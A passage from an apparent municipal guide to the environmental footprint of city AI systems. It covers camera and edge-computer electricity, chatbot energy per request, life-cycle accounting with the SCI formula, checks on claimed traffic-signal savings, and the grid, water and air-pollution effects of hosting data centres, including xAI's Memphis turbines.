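The follow-up study also measured workstations, so they can be roughly compared with edge computers. The most efficient workstation handled 74 streams at 196 W, and the smaller edge computer handled 20 streams at 45 W. The table applies these figures to the example city's 1,000 cameras.

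| | 50 edge computers | 14 workstations in a server room |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity a year | 20 MWh | 34 MWh at a PUE of 1.4 |
| Data sent | Counts and short summaries | 12.4 terabytes of video a day |
| When demand is low | Each computer stays on for its own cameras | Staff can shut some down or give them other work |
| Privacy and security | Video can stay in the street, but there are 50 boxes to protect | All video passes through one place, which is easier to guard and worse to lose |

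Edge computing saves electricity, but the saving is small compared with the 87.6 MWh that the cameras use in either case. More than two-thirds of the saving comes from the server room's cooling and power equipment, and it shrinks if the street cabinets need fans. The saving also assumes that each edge computer serves as many cameras as it can handle. The example city has 100 edge computers with ten cameras each, so it probably uses more electricity than it needs to, although the spare capacity helps when a computer breaks down.

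Avoiding video transfers saves little electricity on a city's fibre network unless the city can remove network equipment, although suppliers often cite it as a benefit of edge computing. *Evaluating Device-First Continuum AI (DFC-AI) for Autonomous Operations in the Energy Sector* (2025) puts the saving from on-device processing at 49 to 97 percent in three energy-industry scenarios, and attributes the larger savings to avoided transfers. But at the 0.6 watt-hours per gigabyte which that comparison assumes, sending all the video from 1,000 cameras over the city's network would take only 2.7 MWh a year. Network equipment also draws much of its power whether or not it carries data. If the city records the video centrally, it has to send the video even with edge computing.

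Privacy is therefore a better reason than electricity use to choose edge computers, provided that they delete the pictures. Fourteen workstations may be better for a city that changes its software often or wants fewer machines to make, update and throw away.

### Chatbots and office assistants

A language model's electricity use is measured per request. Google put the median text request to its Gemini apps at 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025, Microsoft's researchers reported a median of 0.31 Wh, and OpenAI's chief executive gave an average of 0.34 Wh. A yearly total depends on the mean, which a few very demanding requests can raise above the median. Garland and Heneghan estimated a median of 0.297 Wh and a mean of 0.797 Wh for large commercial models. The most demanding tenth of requests used 58 percent of the electricity.

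The type of request affects energy use even more. The mean is 0.261 Wh for ordinary chat, 0.859 Wh for answers that draw on retrieved documents, 1.6 Wh for step-by-step reasoning and 5.5 Wh for the hardest problems. A city chatbot that answers from the city's own web pages belongs to the second type. At 2,000 requests a day, about as many as the chatbot of New York's youth department gets, it would use 0.63 MWh a year, a third of 1 percent of the example city's total. Even if every request were one of the hardest problems, it would use only 4 MWh a year. These figures already include cooling and spare capacity, so multiplying them by PUE again would count the cooling twice.

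Office assistants could use more electricity, because staff send far more requests than residents do. If 5,000 city employees each send 30 messages a week for 46 weeks, they use about 5.5 MWh a year at the overall mean energy per message. AI agents make this estimate uncertain, because they may call the model many times for one instruction. For a university with 20,000 students, Garland and Heneghan estimate 17.3 MWh in 2026 and 287 MWh in a 2030 scenario with heavy use of agents, which they describe as a stress test with a range of 42 to 831 MWh. If staff use in the city grew in the same proportion, it would reach about 91 MWh a year, slightly more than the 1,000 cameras use. The city should ask its supplier for the number of model calls as well as messages.

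Running a small model on the city's own hardware does not necessarily save electricity. Ahmed and colleagues measured six small models that turned operators' instructions into network settings on a powerful graphics processor. Without reasoning, each request used 0.044 to 0.148 Wh. But the processor drew more than 100 W while idle, and at 10,000 requests a day, this idle power made up 81 to 97 percent of its electricity use. At the example city's 2,000 requests a day, idle power alone adds at least 1.2 Wh per request, not counting the rest of the server or the cooling. That is more than a much larger commercial model needs, because a commercial service shares its processors among many customers. A city may still prefer its own model to keep residents' questions on its own systems, and it can reduce idle time by giving the processor other work.

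Published figures for chips alone underestimate a city AI system's electricity use because they leave out the other equipment it needs. According to *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks* (2026), Google's AI systems used about 1.7 times as much electricity in total as their active chips did.

### Ways to cut electricity use

| Change | Effect | Conditions |
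|---|---|---|
| Assign video streams to edge computers by measured power, not by capacity | 116 W instead of 209 to 236 W | Arya and colleagues: 50 traffic streams, calculated from measured devices |
| Use the lightest acceptable detection model | About 58% less energy for detection; accuracy score falls from 0.525 to 0.430 | Yang and colleagues: one image a second, simulation with measured power |
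| Switch off step-by-step reasoning | 71 to 86% less per request | Ahmed and colleagues: six small language models |
| Process 64 requests together | 69 to 95% less per request, but slow answers take 10 seconds or more | Ahmed and colleagues: same models |
| Use a compact number format and efficient serving software | 0.0011 Wh per request instead of 0.12 Wh | *Understanding Efficiency*: one mid-sized language model, processor only |

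Each percentage applies to one part of the system. The 58 percent, for example, covers only the energy used for detection, not the power the edge computer draws between images. At one image a second, detection averaged less than 1 W even with the most accurate model. If the computer draws 4 W while idle, the lighter model would cut its total electricity use by roughly a tenth. The accuracy test is the place to decide whether a lower score is acceptable, because a missed vehicle in a traffic count matters less than a false match on a hot list.

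Switching off reasoning is the easiest change. In the test, accuracy fell by at most two points out of 100 for the three best models, but by more than 25 for one of the weaker ones. Processing many requests together suits overnight work such as sorting complaints, but not chatbots, because residents will not wait half a minute for a reply.

Lowering a camera's frame rate reduces its power use by a smaller proportion, because the camera needs some power just to be on. *CO2-Meter* (Fu, Fan and Jiang, 2026) measured a webcam and split its energy use into a fixed amount for each second it is on and a further amount for each frame. If a 10 W street camera needs 8 W just to be on, cutting the frame rate from 25 to five a second lowers its power to 8.4 W, a saving of 16 percent. The gain can be greater at the edge computer, since one that processes 400 frames a second could in theory serve 80 cameras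 at five frames a second instead of 16 at 25. Five frames a second may be plenty for measuring a queue, but a fast car could pass a plate reader between two frames.

Running an AI system when the grid is cleaner reduces its emissions but not its electricity use. Yang and colleagues simulated a security camera in California with a small battery that charged when the grid was clean, and software that chose lighter models at suitable moments. Emissions from detection fell by 37.3 percent with almost no loss of accuracy. The battery wastes about a tenth of the electricity that goes into it, and the method brought little benefit where hydropower kept the grid clean all day. A city can get some of the same benefit without batteries by scheduling work that can wait, such as retraining a model, for cleaner hours, but it can't delay live alerts.

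The example city's most reliable way to save electricity is to have fewer cameras. Removing 100 that nobody uses would save 8.8 MWh a year, about 14 times what the chatbot needs, and more if the city also removes the computers that analyse their video. Staff should read the meter before and after any change. If the reading hardly changes, the equipment is probably still running with nothing to do.

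## Measuring the environmental footprint and checking claimed savings

The example city's system uses 184 MWh of electricity a year, but the environmental harm depends on where that electricity comes from. Producing one kilowatt-hour emits less than 0.1 kg of carbon dioxide in France and about 0.7 kg in India, according to grid data that Fu and colleagues cite. The electricity figure also leaves out the factories that made the cameras, the water power stations evaporate and the equipment the city throws away. A footprint study includes all of these, and the city needs one to check any supplier's claim that a system saves more emissions than it causes.

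### The steps of a footprint study

The city first sets the boundary, which is the list of things it will count. For plate readers, this should include the cameras, edge computers, network equipment, servers and a share of any cloud service. As with electricity, the city can leave out cameras it already had, as long as it states this. Boundaries can change a result enormously. Fu and colleagues count 1.4 kg of emissions for making the small camera attached to their test computers, while manufacturers of finished outdoor cameras declare at least 12 kg. (All emissions here are in carbon dioxide equivalent, which converts other greenhouse gases to the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.)

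Next, the city chooses a functional unit, the unit of service for which it states the footprint. One camera running for one year works well. One analysed video frame is a poor choice, because a supplier could lower the footprint per frame by analysing frames that nobody needs.

The city then multiplies the electricity used by the grid's emissions per kilowatt-hour to get the operational emissions. It calculates the embodied emissions by adding up the emissions from manufacturing, transporting and disposing of the equipment, then dividing the total by the equipment's years of service.

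Greenhouse gases are only part of the footprint, and a city that measured nothing else would underestimate the impact of manufacturing. Schneider Electric's *Product Environmental Profile* (2021) covers a small outdoor home camera over ten years. Electricity causes 88 percent of the camera's climate impact, but manufacturing causes 99 percent of its mineral resource depletion. Manufacturing also produces 5.35 kg of hazardous waste, about 15 times the camera's weight.

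An AI system uses water through cooling at the server room and evaporation at power stations. A small air-cooled server room uses almost no water. If the power stations evaporate 1.5 litres per kWh, the example city's system accounts for 276 cubic metres a year, about as much as six Europeans use at home. Published figures may measure something else. Schneider Electric's figure of 389 cubic metres for its one camera, or nearly 1,800 litres for each kWh the camera uses, probably includes water that flows through power stations and back into the river. The city should therefore ask suppliers how much water is consumed and not returned.

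The example city discards 200 cameras and 20 edge computers a year. At 1.8 kg each, the cameras weigh 360 kg in total, but their circuit boards need separate treatment. The Swedish camera maker Axis has no take-back programme and acknowledges that its products may end up in landfill in places with poor recycling. The city should name a recycler before it buys equipment, and staff should erase stored footage and passwords before the equipment leaves.

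Finally, the city gives each input a low, likely and high value and changes them one at a time to see which matters most. In a more elaborate version of this test, Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026), in *Measured from the feed*, simulated 10,000 combinations of inputs for commercial AI video generation. The high estimate of electricity use was 2.4 times the low one, but for emissions the ratio was 17.1, mainly because they did not know which grids supplied the computers. A city knows its grid, so it can remove most of this uncertainty by looking up the grid's emissions per kilowatt-hour.

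### The Software Carbon Intensity formula

The Green Software Foundation, an industry body whose steering members include Google, Microsoft and Siemens, combines the carbon part of these steps in one formula. The formula became an international standard, ISO/IEC 21031, in 2024.

SCI = (E × I + M) / R

E is the electricity the software uses, in kWh. I is the carbon intensity of that electricity, in kilograms per kWh. M is the software's share of the embodied emissions, so if a server spends half its time on payroll, only half of its manufacturing emissions count. R is the number of functional units. The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification* allows the user to measure the inputs in operation or model them in a laboratory, so two scores for the same system can rest on very different evidence.

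For the example city, E is 184,000 kWh and R is 1,000 camera-years. At 0.35 kg per kWh, the operational emissions are 64 tonnes a year. If making the equipment emitted 75 tonnes, spreading that over five years adds 15 tonnes a year. The total is 79 tonnes a year, or 79 kg per camera, which is about what burning 35 litres of petrol emits.

On a clean grid at 0.05 kg per kWh, the total falls to about 24 tonnes, and manufacturing accounts for 62 percent of it. To cut emissions, a city with dirty electricity should therefore look first for equipment that uses less of it, while buying fewer devices and keeping them longer matters more in a city with clean electricity.

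The formula was written for software in general and gives little guidance on training an AI model, which happens once and serves many customers. An extension for AI, ratified in late 2025, addresses this, and the Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Specification Ratified* describes its two scores. The provider score covers developing, training and deploying the model, and the consumer score covers running and monitoring it. A city can calculate the consumer score itself but has to get the provider score from the supplier. The extension covers camera analysis as well as language models. The foundation's *Measure AI's Carbon Footprint with Purpose* lists the extension's stages, from planning to decommissioning.

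The extension is voluntary. The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026) presents the method as a way to meet the Act's environmental provisions, but the main one requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' energy consumption for regulators. It does not entitle cities to the figures, so a city has to ask for them in the tender.

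### Real figures for the equipment

The 75 tonnes in the example is an assumption. To replace it, the city needs manufacturing figures for cameras, edge computers and servers, but good figures are scarce.

Pirson and Bol (2021), in *Assessing the embodied carbon footprint of IoT edge devices*, estimated the emissions from making small connected devices. They took apart an occupancy sensor and a home assistant, used published teardowns for a drone and a smartwatch, and added up the emissions from chips, circuit boards, casings, batteries and transport. They estimated emissions of 1.4 kg for the sensor and 7.3 kg (range 3.8 to 14.9 kg) for the home assistant. In their model, the most complex device causes 158 times the emissions of the simplest, so a city can't rely on an average per connected device.

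Pirson and Bol's estimates are probably too low. Google and Apple publish production footprints up to three times as high for similar products. Adding up known parts misses factory processes that outsiders don't know about, and Pirson and Bol suggest roughly doubling their results.

Manufacturers' figures cover complete cameras. Schneider Electric gives 13.3 kg for its home camera, and the product database One Click LCA lists 12 kg for another small outdoor model. Axis reports an average of 18 kg for materials and manufacturing plus 6.9 kg for transport, across everything it sold in 2025. Larger cameras have far higher emissions. An entry in One Click LCA's *EPD* (2024) gives 83.8 kg for a streaming camera that follows people automatically, and One Click LCA (2022) gives 283 kg for a camera that turns and zooms. These two weigh 3.9 and 4.7 kg, so weight cannot explain the difference between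 them. It may come from their electronics or from different methods and databases. Neither is a typical street camera, and Schneider Electric warns against comparing its profile with those from other programmes.

Fu and colleagues calculated 4.6 kg for a simple edge computer and 15.7 kg for a powerful one, counting only the circuit board, main chip and memory. Coignion and colleagues cite about 300 kg for one server graphics card, roughly four times the figure of a decade ago. The table uses these sources for the example city, but the number of graphics cards and the doubling for missing parts are assumptions.

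| Equipment | Emissions from making it | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cameras | 25 kg each, the Axis average with transport | 25 |
| 100 edge computers | 31 kg each, twice Fu and colleagues' figure for the powerful model | 3 |
| Servers | Ten graphics cards at 300 kg each, doubled to include the other parts | 6 |
| Total | | 34 |

This is less than half of the assumed 75 tonnes, so it adds 7 tonnes a year instead of 15 and lowers the total from 79 to 71 kg per camera-year. On the clean grid, the total is 16 tonnes a year, and manufacturing makes up a little over 40 percent of it instead of 62. Manufacturing would make up most of the total there only if the cameras were large or the city replaced them early.

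Street furniture could easily add more to the footprint than the electronics. Making steel emits about 2 kg of CO2e per kilogram, so a new 100 kg pole adds 200 kg, eight times as much as the camera on it. Spread over 30 years, the pole still adds about 7 kg a year, compared with 5 kg for a camera that lasts five years. Using existing poles is therefore one of the simplest ways to keep the footprint down.

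### Choices that change the answer

Two analysts assessing the same equipment can get very different totals. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the example city's result.

| Calculation | Kg per camera-year |
|---|---|
| Base case: 0.35 kg per kWh, five-year life, 34 tonnes of equipment | 71 |
| Marginal grid emissions, assumed to be 0.6 kg per kWh | 117 |
| Cameras that cause 84 kg each to make | 83 |
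| Equipment lasts ten years | 68 |
| No manufacturing data from suppliers, so the city counts it as zero | 64 |
| Cameras left out because the city already had them | 36 |
| Clean grid at 0.05 kg per kWh | 16 |
| Green certificates for all electricity, counted as zero emissions | 7 |

Average grid emissions are the total emissions of all power stations divided by the electricity they produce. Marginal emissions come from the stations that increase output when someone uses more electricity. These are often gas or coal plants, because solar and wind farms usually already produce all they can. Huang and colleagues use marginal emissions for this reason. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) specification* (2024) also defines I as the local marginal intensity, so the 0.35 kg in the example is correct only if it is a marginal figure.

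Nobody can meter marginal emissions directly, and cameras that run for years may lead power companies to build new plants, which could be cleaner than the ones that respond to extra demand today. Average emissions suit a city's yearly report better because all users' shares add up to the grid's total, while marginal emissions are better for deciding whether to add or remove a system. Either way, the city should use figures for its own grid. Huang and colleagues calculated the emissions of one AI task as 1.03 grams in Saskatchewan and 0.07 grams in neighbouring Manitoba.

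Green certificates can lower a buyer's reported emissions without lowering actual emissions. The buyer pays for proof that a renewable plant produced a certain amount of electricity. Market-based accounting lets the buyer count that much of its own electricity use as clean, while location-based accounting uses the emissions of the local grid. From 2022 to 2025, Axis's market-based emissions from purchased energy fell by 54.1 percent, but its location-based emissions rose by 1.4 percent. A long-term contract that finances a new wind farm can reduce actual emissions, whereas a certificate from an old hydropower plant probably changes them very little. The SCI formula excludes market-based measures and claims of 100 percent renewable energy, according to ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of sci*. A city that buys certificates should report them separately and keep the location-based figure as its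 main result.

Keeping equipment longer usually lowers its footprint, but replacing an inefficient device early can sometimes lower it more. Suppose a new camera uses 7 W instead of 10 W, and manufacturing it emitted 25 kg. At 0.35 kg per kWh, the new camera saves 9 kg a year and offsets its manufacturing emissions in under three years. On the clean grid this takes 19 years, longer than the camera is likely to last. Devices can also need replacing for security reasons when updates end, so the promised update period affects the footprint too.

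Missing data can matter more than any of these choices. The reported emissions of 2N, a subsidiary of Axis, jumped from 1,632 tonnes in 2024 to 54,274 tonnes in 2025, mainly because the 2025 figure was the first to include the electricity its products use, which accounted for 52,200 tonnes. The company still has no data on the goods it buys. If a supplier leaves a field blank, the city should enter an estimate, because counting the blank as zero would reward suppliers for disclosing less.

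### Software estimates compared with meters

Software can estimate the electricity use of many computers more cheaply than technicians can meter them, but the estimates may be far off. *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (Fischer, 2025) checked common estimation methods against external meters in hundreds of AI experiments and found errors of up to 40 percent.

Fu and colleagues built a better estimator by training it on metered data from small language models. Its average error was 10 percent on a simple edge computer and 18 percent on a powerful one, compared with 28 to 107 percent for two older methods. But on the powerful computer, only about half of its estimates came within 10 percent of the meter reading. That is accurate enough for a city's yearly total, where errors in both directions partly cancel out, but not for choosing between two products whose consumption differs by 5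 percent.

An accurate estimate of an AI model's consumption can still miss most of the electricity a system uses. In a virtual reality assistant that Fu and colleagues tested, the language model used 2 to 12 percent of the total, while the screen used more than half. Coignion and colleagues estimate that generating a video takes 4.1 times as much electricity as the graphics processor alone uses, once they include idle machines, cooling, training and storage.

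Huang and colleagues found a similar difference when they compared tools. NVIDIA's basic monitoring program reads only the graphics processor, while CodeCarbon and CarbonTracker also cover the main processor and memory. None of these tools measures a street camera or the fan in its cabinet. A city can correct for this by running the software alongside a meter for a week. If the meter shows 1.3 kWh for every 1 kWh estimated, staff multiply later estimates by 1.3 and repeat the test whenever the hardware or software changes.

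### Testing a claim that AI cuts emissions

A supplier that promises lower emissions is comparing the city's emissions under the system to what they would have been otherwise, known as the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual directly, so suppliers often use last year's emissions instead. But traffic also changes with fuel prices, roadworks and the weather, and the city might have improved its signals anyway.

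The most complete method for checking claimed savings is *Enabling the Net Zero transition* (2025), also known as L.1480, from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. It distinguishes three kinds of effect. First-order effects are the digital system's own emissions. Second-order effects are the changes the system causes elsewhere, such as less fuel burnt at junctions. Higher-order effects are wider reactions, including the rebound effect, in which an efficiency gain leads to extra use that cancels part of the saving. The assessor subtracts the system's own emissions from the second-order saving, then considers the higher-order effects.

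Telecoms companies including Orange, Ericsson, Nokia and Huawei supported the current edition of the ITU method, and they benefit if digital technology looks good for the climate. But the method makes it harder to exaggerate savings. In an example of teleworking at Orange, ITU counts the emissions saved by less commuting and also those added by videoconferencing, new daily trips and heating people's homes.

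Suppose traffic in one part of a city emits 5,000 tonnes a year. AI signals would cut this by 10 percent, or 500 tonnes, and a supplier could advertise that figure. But a traffic engineer could save 400 tonnes by retiming the existing signals, so the AI would save only 100 tonnes more. If the AI system itself emits 79 tonnes, its net saving over retiming is 21 tonnes.

Rebound could cancel the remaining savings. If faster trips increase traffic through the retimed signals by just half a percent, emissions rise by about 22 tonnes. Such an increase is plausible. Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, found that driving in American cities rises roughly in proportion to the length of their major highways. They studied new roads, and retimed signals probably attract less traffic, but in both cases people drive more because driving takes less time.

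Rebound can also occur in the AI system itself. If analysis becomes cheaper, the example city might double its cameras and edge computers while keeping the same servers. Emissions per camera would fall from 71 to 60 kg because more cameras would share each server, but total emissions would rise from 71 to 120 tonnes. The SCI score would improve despite this increase, so the city should always publish the total next to the score.

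Growth in use can outweigh efficiency gains on a much larger scale. In Coignion and colleagues' main scenario, emissions from AI video generation rise almost 75-fold by 2030 despite better hardware and software, because people make more, longer and sharper videos. If use stayed at its 2026 level, the same improvements would cut emissions by about two-fifths. Not all of the growth in use is rebound, since people would make more videos even without the efficiency gains.

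### Pittsburgh's Surtrac and Google's Green Light

Surtrac is an adaptive signal system from Carnegie Mellon University. Each junction has its own computer, which uses camera data to plan the green times second by second and sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of how many vehicles will arrive. The first pilot began in June 2012 at nine junctions in Pittsburgh's East Liberty neighbourhood.

Smith, Barlow and colleagues (2013), who developed Surtrac, evaluated it in *Smart Urban Signal Networks*. They timed drives through the area under the existing signal plans and then under Surtrac, and measured a drop of more than 25 percent in average travel time and about 40 percent in waiting time. They calculated fuel use from speeds, stops and waiting times, and then emissions from fuel use, without measuring exhaust gases. The calculated reduction in emissions was about 21 percent, or 588 tonnes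 a year for the nine junctions.

The time savings are large enough that some benefit is very likely. The emissions figure is less certain, because it depends on the fuel model and on traffic staying the same. A test done soon after the change misses drivers who later switch to the faster route. Car travel times also leave out pedestrians, who may wait longer at a junction that gives priority to the largest flows. A company began selling Surtrac in 2015, so a city should want confirmation from someone who doesn't profit from the result.

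Google's Green Light works without new street equipment. Google uses driving data from its maps service to work out how traffic moves through a junction, then recommends changes that city engineers can make to the existing signals. In October 2023 Google reported that the project covered 70 junctions in 12 cities, including Hamburg, Seattle and Rio de Janeiro. It gave early estimates of up to 30 percent fewer stops and up to 10 percent lower emissions at junctions.

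Google compared traffic before and after the changes, then estimated emissions with a US government model that treated all vehicles as one fuel-burning type. As with Surtrac, the developer evaluated its own system and modelled the emissions instead of measuring them. "Up to" describes the best cases, so the average saving is lower, and a 10 percent cut in emissions at a junction is a much smaller percentage cut over a whole trip. But because Green Light adds almost no hardware, even a small saving could exceed its footprint.

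*The status quo*, Jieutsa's study based on 77 documents and 13 interviews with local officials in the province of Quebec, reports that Quebec City also works with Google on Green Light. Jieutsa argues that AI deepens cities' dependence on outside companies and their focus on efficiency. A city that depends on Google for the traffic data, the recommendations and the results cannot verify the claimed savings, so it should count vehicles and stops itself at a few of the junctions.

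A good test switches between the new and old signal timing from week to week, in random order, for several months. The old timing should be updated just before the test, so that the AI gets no credit for correcting an outdated plan. Staff count vehicles and stops and measure pedestrian waiting times on every approach, including side streets. They do the same at neighbouring junctions, in case the queues have moved there. Repeating the counts a year later can show whether traffic on these roads has grown more than elsewhere in the city.

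### The saving the example city needs

To break even, the example city's system has to prevent as many tonnes of emissions as it produces, which is 79 a year on the more cautious estimate. Burning about 34,500 litres of petrol emits the same amount, at 2.3 kg per litre. That is a year's fuel for 35 cars using 1,000 litres each. If rebound cancels half of the saving, the system has to save about 159 tonnes a year before rebound.

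Traffic signals could achieve this. The Pittsburgh figure works out at 65 tonnes per junction, so without rebound, two such junctions would be more than enough. If the true saving were a tenth of that, the city would need 13 junctions. The number of junctions needed will grow as electric cars replace petrol cars, because an electric car uses little energy while it waits and recovers some when it brakes.

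A saving of 79 tonnes would be impossible to see in citywide statistics. If road traffic emits one tonne per resident, the city's total is 500,000 tonnes, and the saving is less than 0.02 percent of it. Nobody can credit or blame the AI system for a change in that total, so the evidence has to come from the junctions.

The saving also belongs only to the equipment that produces it. The 20 plate readers find stolen cars but do not shorten queues, and the city could have the better signals without them, so a supplier should not subtract the signals' savings from the plate readers' emissions. Most surveillance equipment produces no environmental saving to offset its footprint.

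### What to demand from suppliers

The city should ask for the data in the table below when it issues the tender. Many suppliers already have the figures. Cisco's *Environmental impact* offers life-cycle assessments and carbon footprints for the company's network equipment, and Axis' *Energy efficiency through innovation* describes cameras with a built-in power meter. Under EU reporting rules, operators of large data centres already collect much of the data in the cloud row.

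| Data | What the city should check |
|---|---|
| Average power of each device | The supplier measured it with the city's settings, by day and by night |
| Emissions from manufacturing and transport | The document names the boundary, method and year, and covers the whole product |
| Expected life, end of security updates and supply of spare parts | All three last at least as long as the planned period of use |
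| Monthly electricity and water use of cloud services | Figures state the location and show emissions without certificates |
| Emissions from training the AI model | The supplier explains how it divides them among its customers |
| Take-back and recycling | A named company accepts the equipment and certifies what happens to it |
| Evidence for claimed savings | The city gets the raw counts, the baseline and the emissions model |

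Some suppliers will say they have no data. The city can score their bids using the highest published figure for a comparable product, and replace it as soon as the supplier provides a documented one. A small supplier may find a full life-cycle assessment too expensive, but it can still measure its own camera's power use with a meter and list the main parts.

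## Deciding whether and how to host data centres

Unlike a city's cameras and traffic signals, a data centre mostly serves people who live elsewhere and have no vote on its permit. Its profit goes to its owner. The city has to decide whether the tax revenue and some jobs justify the noise for neighbours and possibly higher electricity bills for everyone on the same grid.

A data centre that draws 25 megawatts (MW) all year uses 219,000 megawatt-hours (MWh). That is about 1,200 times what the example city's own AI system uses, or about what 51,000 French households use. Such a site is small by the AI industry's standards. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts data centres' share of US electricity at about 4.7 percent in 2024 and between 9.5 and 15.3 percent by 2030.

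### Grid capacity and electricity bills

The effect on the grid depends heavily on where a data centre connects. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modelled the Texas grid in summer and added 5,000 MW of demand at one place at a time, with no new power plants or lines. When they added it at Houston, 34.5 gigawatt-hours of demand went unmet over the season. When they added it at Childress, a small town in the Texas Panhandle, the shortfall was 18,700 gigawatt-hours. A city needs a study of the actual connection point, because a regional average could hide a problem of this size.

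When a data centre reserves grid capacity, no one else can use it. In 2022 London's city government warned that new housing in parts of west London might wait until the 2030s for a grid connection, partly because data centres had taken the capacity.

Studies seem to disagree about how data centres affect household electricity bills. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, found that data centres slightly lowered US electricity rates between 2015 and 2024. Much of a bill pays for lines and power plants that cost the same however much electricity customers use, so a large new customer spreads those costs over more kilowatt-hours. They estimate that a 10 percent increase in data centre capacity cut residential rates by about 0.4 percent.

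Developers may choose states where electricity is already getting cheaper, which would make data centres appear to lower bills. To avoid this bias, Watten and colleagues used only the data centre growth they could predict from a 1947 plan for interstate highways. The link between the highways and the data centres is rather weak, although their main statistical test allows for that. Two of the three researchers work at EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electricity companies. State averages can also miss a price rise in one city.

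Zhou and colleagues modelled 371 announced projects in Texas, which would need 38,900 MW by 2030. That is nearly twice the capacity that the whole country added in the decade Watten and colleagues studied. In the main case, households would pay 1.64 cents more per kWh from May to October, or about $16 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kWh. The increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents per kWh, depending on the year's weather.

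Both results can be right, because data centres can lower bills while a grid has spare capacity and raise them once it runs short. Watten and colleagues warn that supply constraints could reverse their finding. This may already be happening in PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States. Zhou and colleagues note that data centres were the main cause of a record rise in its capacity prices for 2025–26. A city should ask its grid operator how much spare capacity remains.

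Politicians often promise that data centres will pay for their own grid upgrades, and Maryland made this a legal requirement in May 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). The rule is fair, but in the Texas model only 32 percent of the increase came from transmission charges. The other 68 percent came from higher wholesale prices, which households pay even if the developer covers every grid upgrade. Allowing gas plants next to the data centres cut the increase to 0.92 cents, mainly by lowering wholesale prices, but people living nearby would breathe the exhaust.

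### Cooling with water or with electricity

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 0.68 kWh of heat, so a site that removes two-thirds of its heat this way uses roughly one litre per kWh of electricity. Dry cooling uses fans and chillers instead, and needs more electricity. In the table, it is assumed to need 10 percent more. Power stations are assumed to use 1.5 litres of water and produce 0.35 kg of emissions per kWh, the same figures used for the example city's footprint.

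| 25 MW site, per year | Evaporative cooling | Dry cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 219,000 MWh | 240,900 MWh |
| Water evaporated on site | 219,000 m³ | Almost none |
| Water evaporated at power stations | 328,500 m³ | 361,400 m³ |
| Emissions | 76,700 tonnes | 84,300 tonnes |

Dry cooling saves the city as much water as about 4,800 Europeans use at home, but it adds 7,700 tonnes of emissions and slightly increases evaporation at power stations. It makes sense in a dry city with clean electricity, while a city that has plenty of water but relies on coal power might reasonably choose evaporative cooling.

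The permit should limit daily water use because a yearly total can miss the peaks. Evaporative cooling systems use the most water on the hottest days, when residents also need it. Treated wastewater can replace drinking water in some systems.

### Jobs, taxes and waste heat

Data centres create few permanent jobs. Virginia's legislative auditors found in 2024 that a typical large data centre employs about 50 people once it is running, compared with up to 1,500 at the height of construction. Tax revenue is usually a stronger argument for hosting one than jobs, provided that the city subtracts any tax breaks and compares the result with other uses of the land.

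Waste heat from data centres could in principle warm thousands of homes, but it is usually too cool for existing heating networks. Heat pumps can raise its temperature, but they use more electricity. Data centres also produce heat all summer, when few people want it. In Tallaght, a suburb of Dublin, an Amazon data centre has supplied heat to council buildings and a university campus since 2023. This works because the buildings are nearby and connected by a heating network. A developer's promise of reusable heat has little value without such a network.

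### Generators, turbines and noise

Most data centres have diesel generators for power cuts. If generators producing 25 MW run for 50 hours a year, including tests, and emit 6 kg of nitrogen oxides per MWh, they release about 7.5 tonnes of these gases a year. Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help to form smog and fine particles. Because tests concentrate the pollution in a few hours, the permit should ban testing on days when air quality is already poor.

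Gas turbines that supply the site all year are a much bigger source of nitrogen oxides. At the average rates Qiang and colleagues calculated for a fleet near Memphis, the turbines would emit about 100 tonnes a year without selective catalytic reduction (SCR) and about nine with it. SCR uses ammonia to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water.

Turbines also make noise day and night. In *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, Gaffney describes a constant droning near the same fleet, like a plane taking off, and a $7 million sound wall that does little to muffle it. One family's children say the noise keeps them awake. A city should measure night-time noise at the nearest homes before construction so that it can later show how much the site has added.

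### Memphis and the Colossus turbines

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, opened its Colossus 1 data centre in southwest Memphis, Tennessee, in September 2024. It ran gas turbines there before it had applied for air permits. In January 2025 it applied for 15 turbines, but thermal images from that April suggested that 33 of 35 were running, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows*.

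The company said the temporary units complied with all applicable laws. Fortune (2025) reports that the company also promised equipment to reduce emissions, and pointed to millions of dollars in local taxes, hundreds of jobs, a $35 million substation and an $80 million water recycling plant. The county permitted 15 turbines in July 2025, on condition that they use selective catalytic reduction (SCR). The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, appealed against the permit.

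Early measurements showed little change in average air quality. University of Memphis researchers calculated that the turbines would raise fine particles by about 1 percent, and satellite data showed no significant change, according to The Conversation's *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*. Other researchers working for TIME found that average nitrogen dioxide levels had risen by 3 percent and peak levels near the site by 79 percent. These results are compatible because they concern different pollutants and because a turbine's plume reaches a given street only when the wind blows that way. The neighbourhoods closest to the site had no permanent air monitor that could have resolved the question.

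The second data centre, Colossus 2, is also in Memphis, but its turbines are just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines needed no permits because they sat on trailers and each would stay for less than 12 months. The NAACP counted at least 27 turbines when it sued in April 2026. By July the state counted 69, with a capacity of about 1,775 MW, or 71 times the 25 MW site.

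Qiang and colleagues compared satellite readings of nitrogen dioxide around the turbines with readings 10 to 20 km away, then with readings from the same days and hours in the two previous years. From April to July 2026, the local level rose by about half, the most abnormal increase at any of 656 urban locations in the country since 2020. The increase grew as the company added turbines. It extended downwind and was strongest in weak winds, as one would expect from a local source. Two nearby power stations would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to cause the increase.

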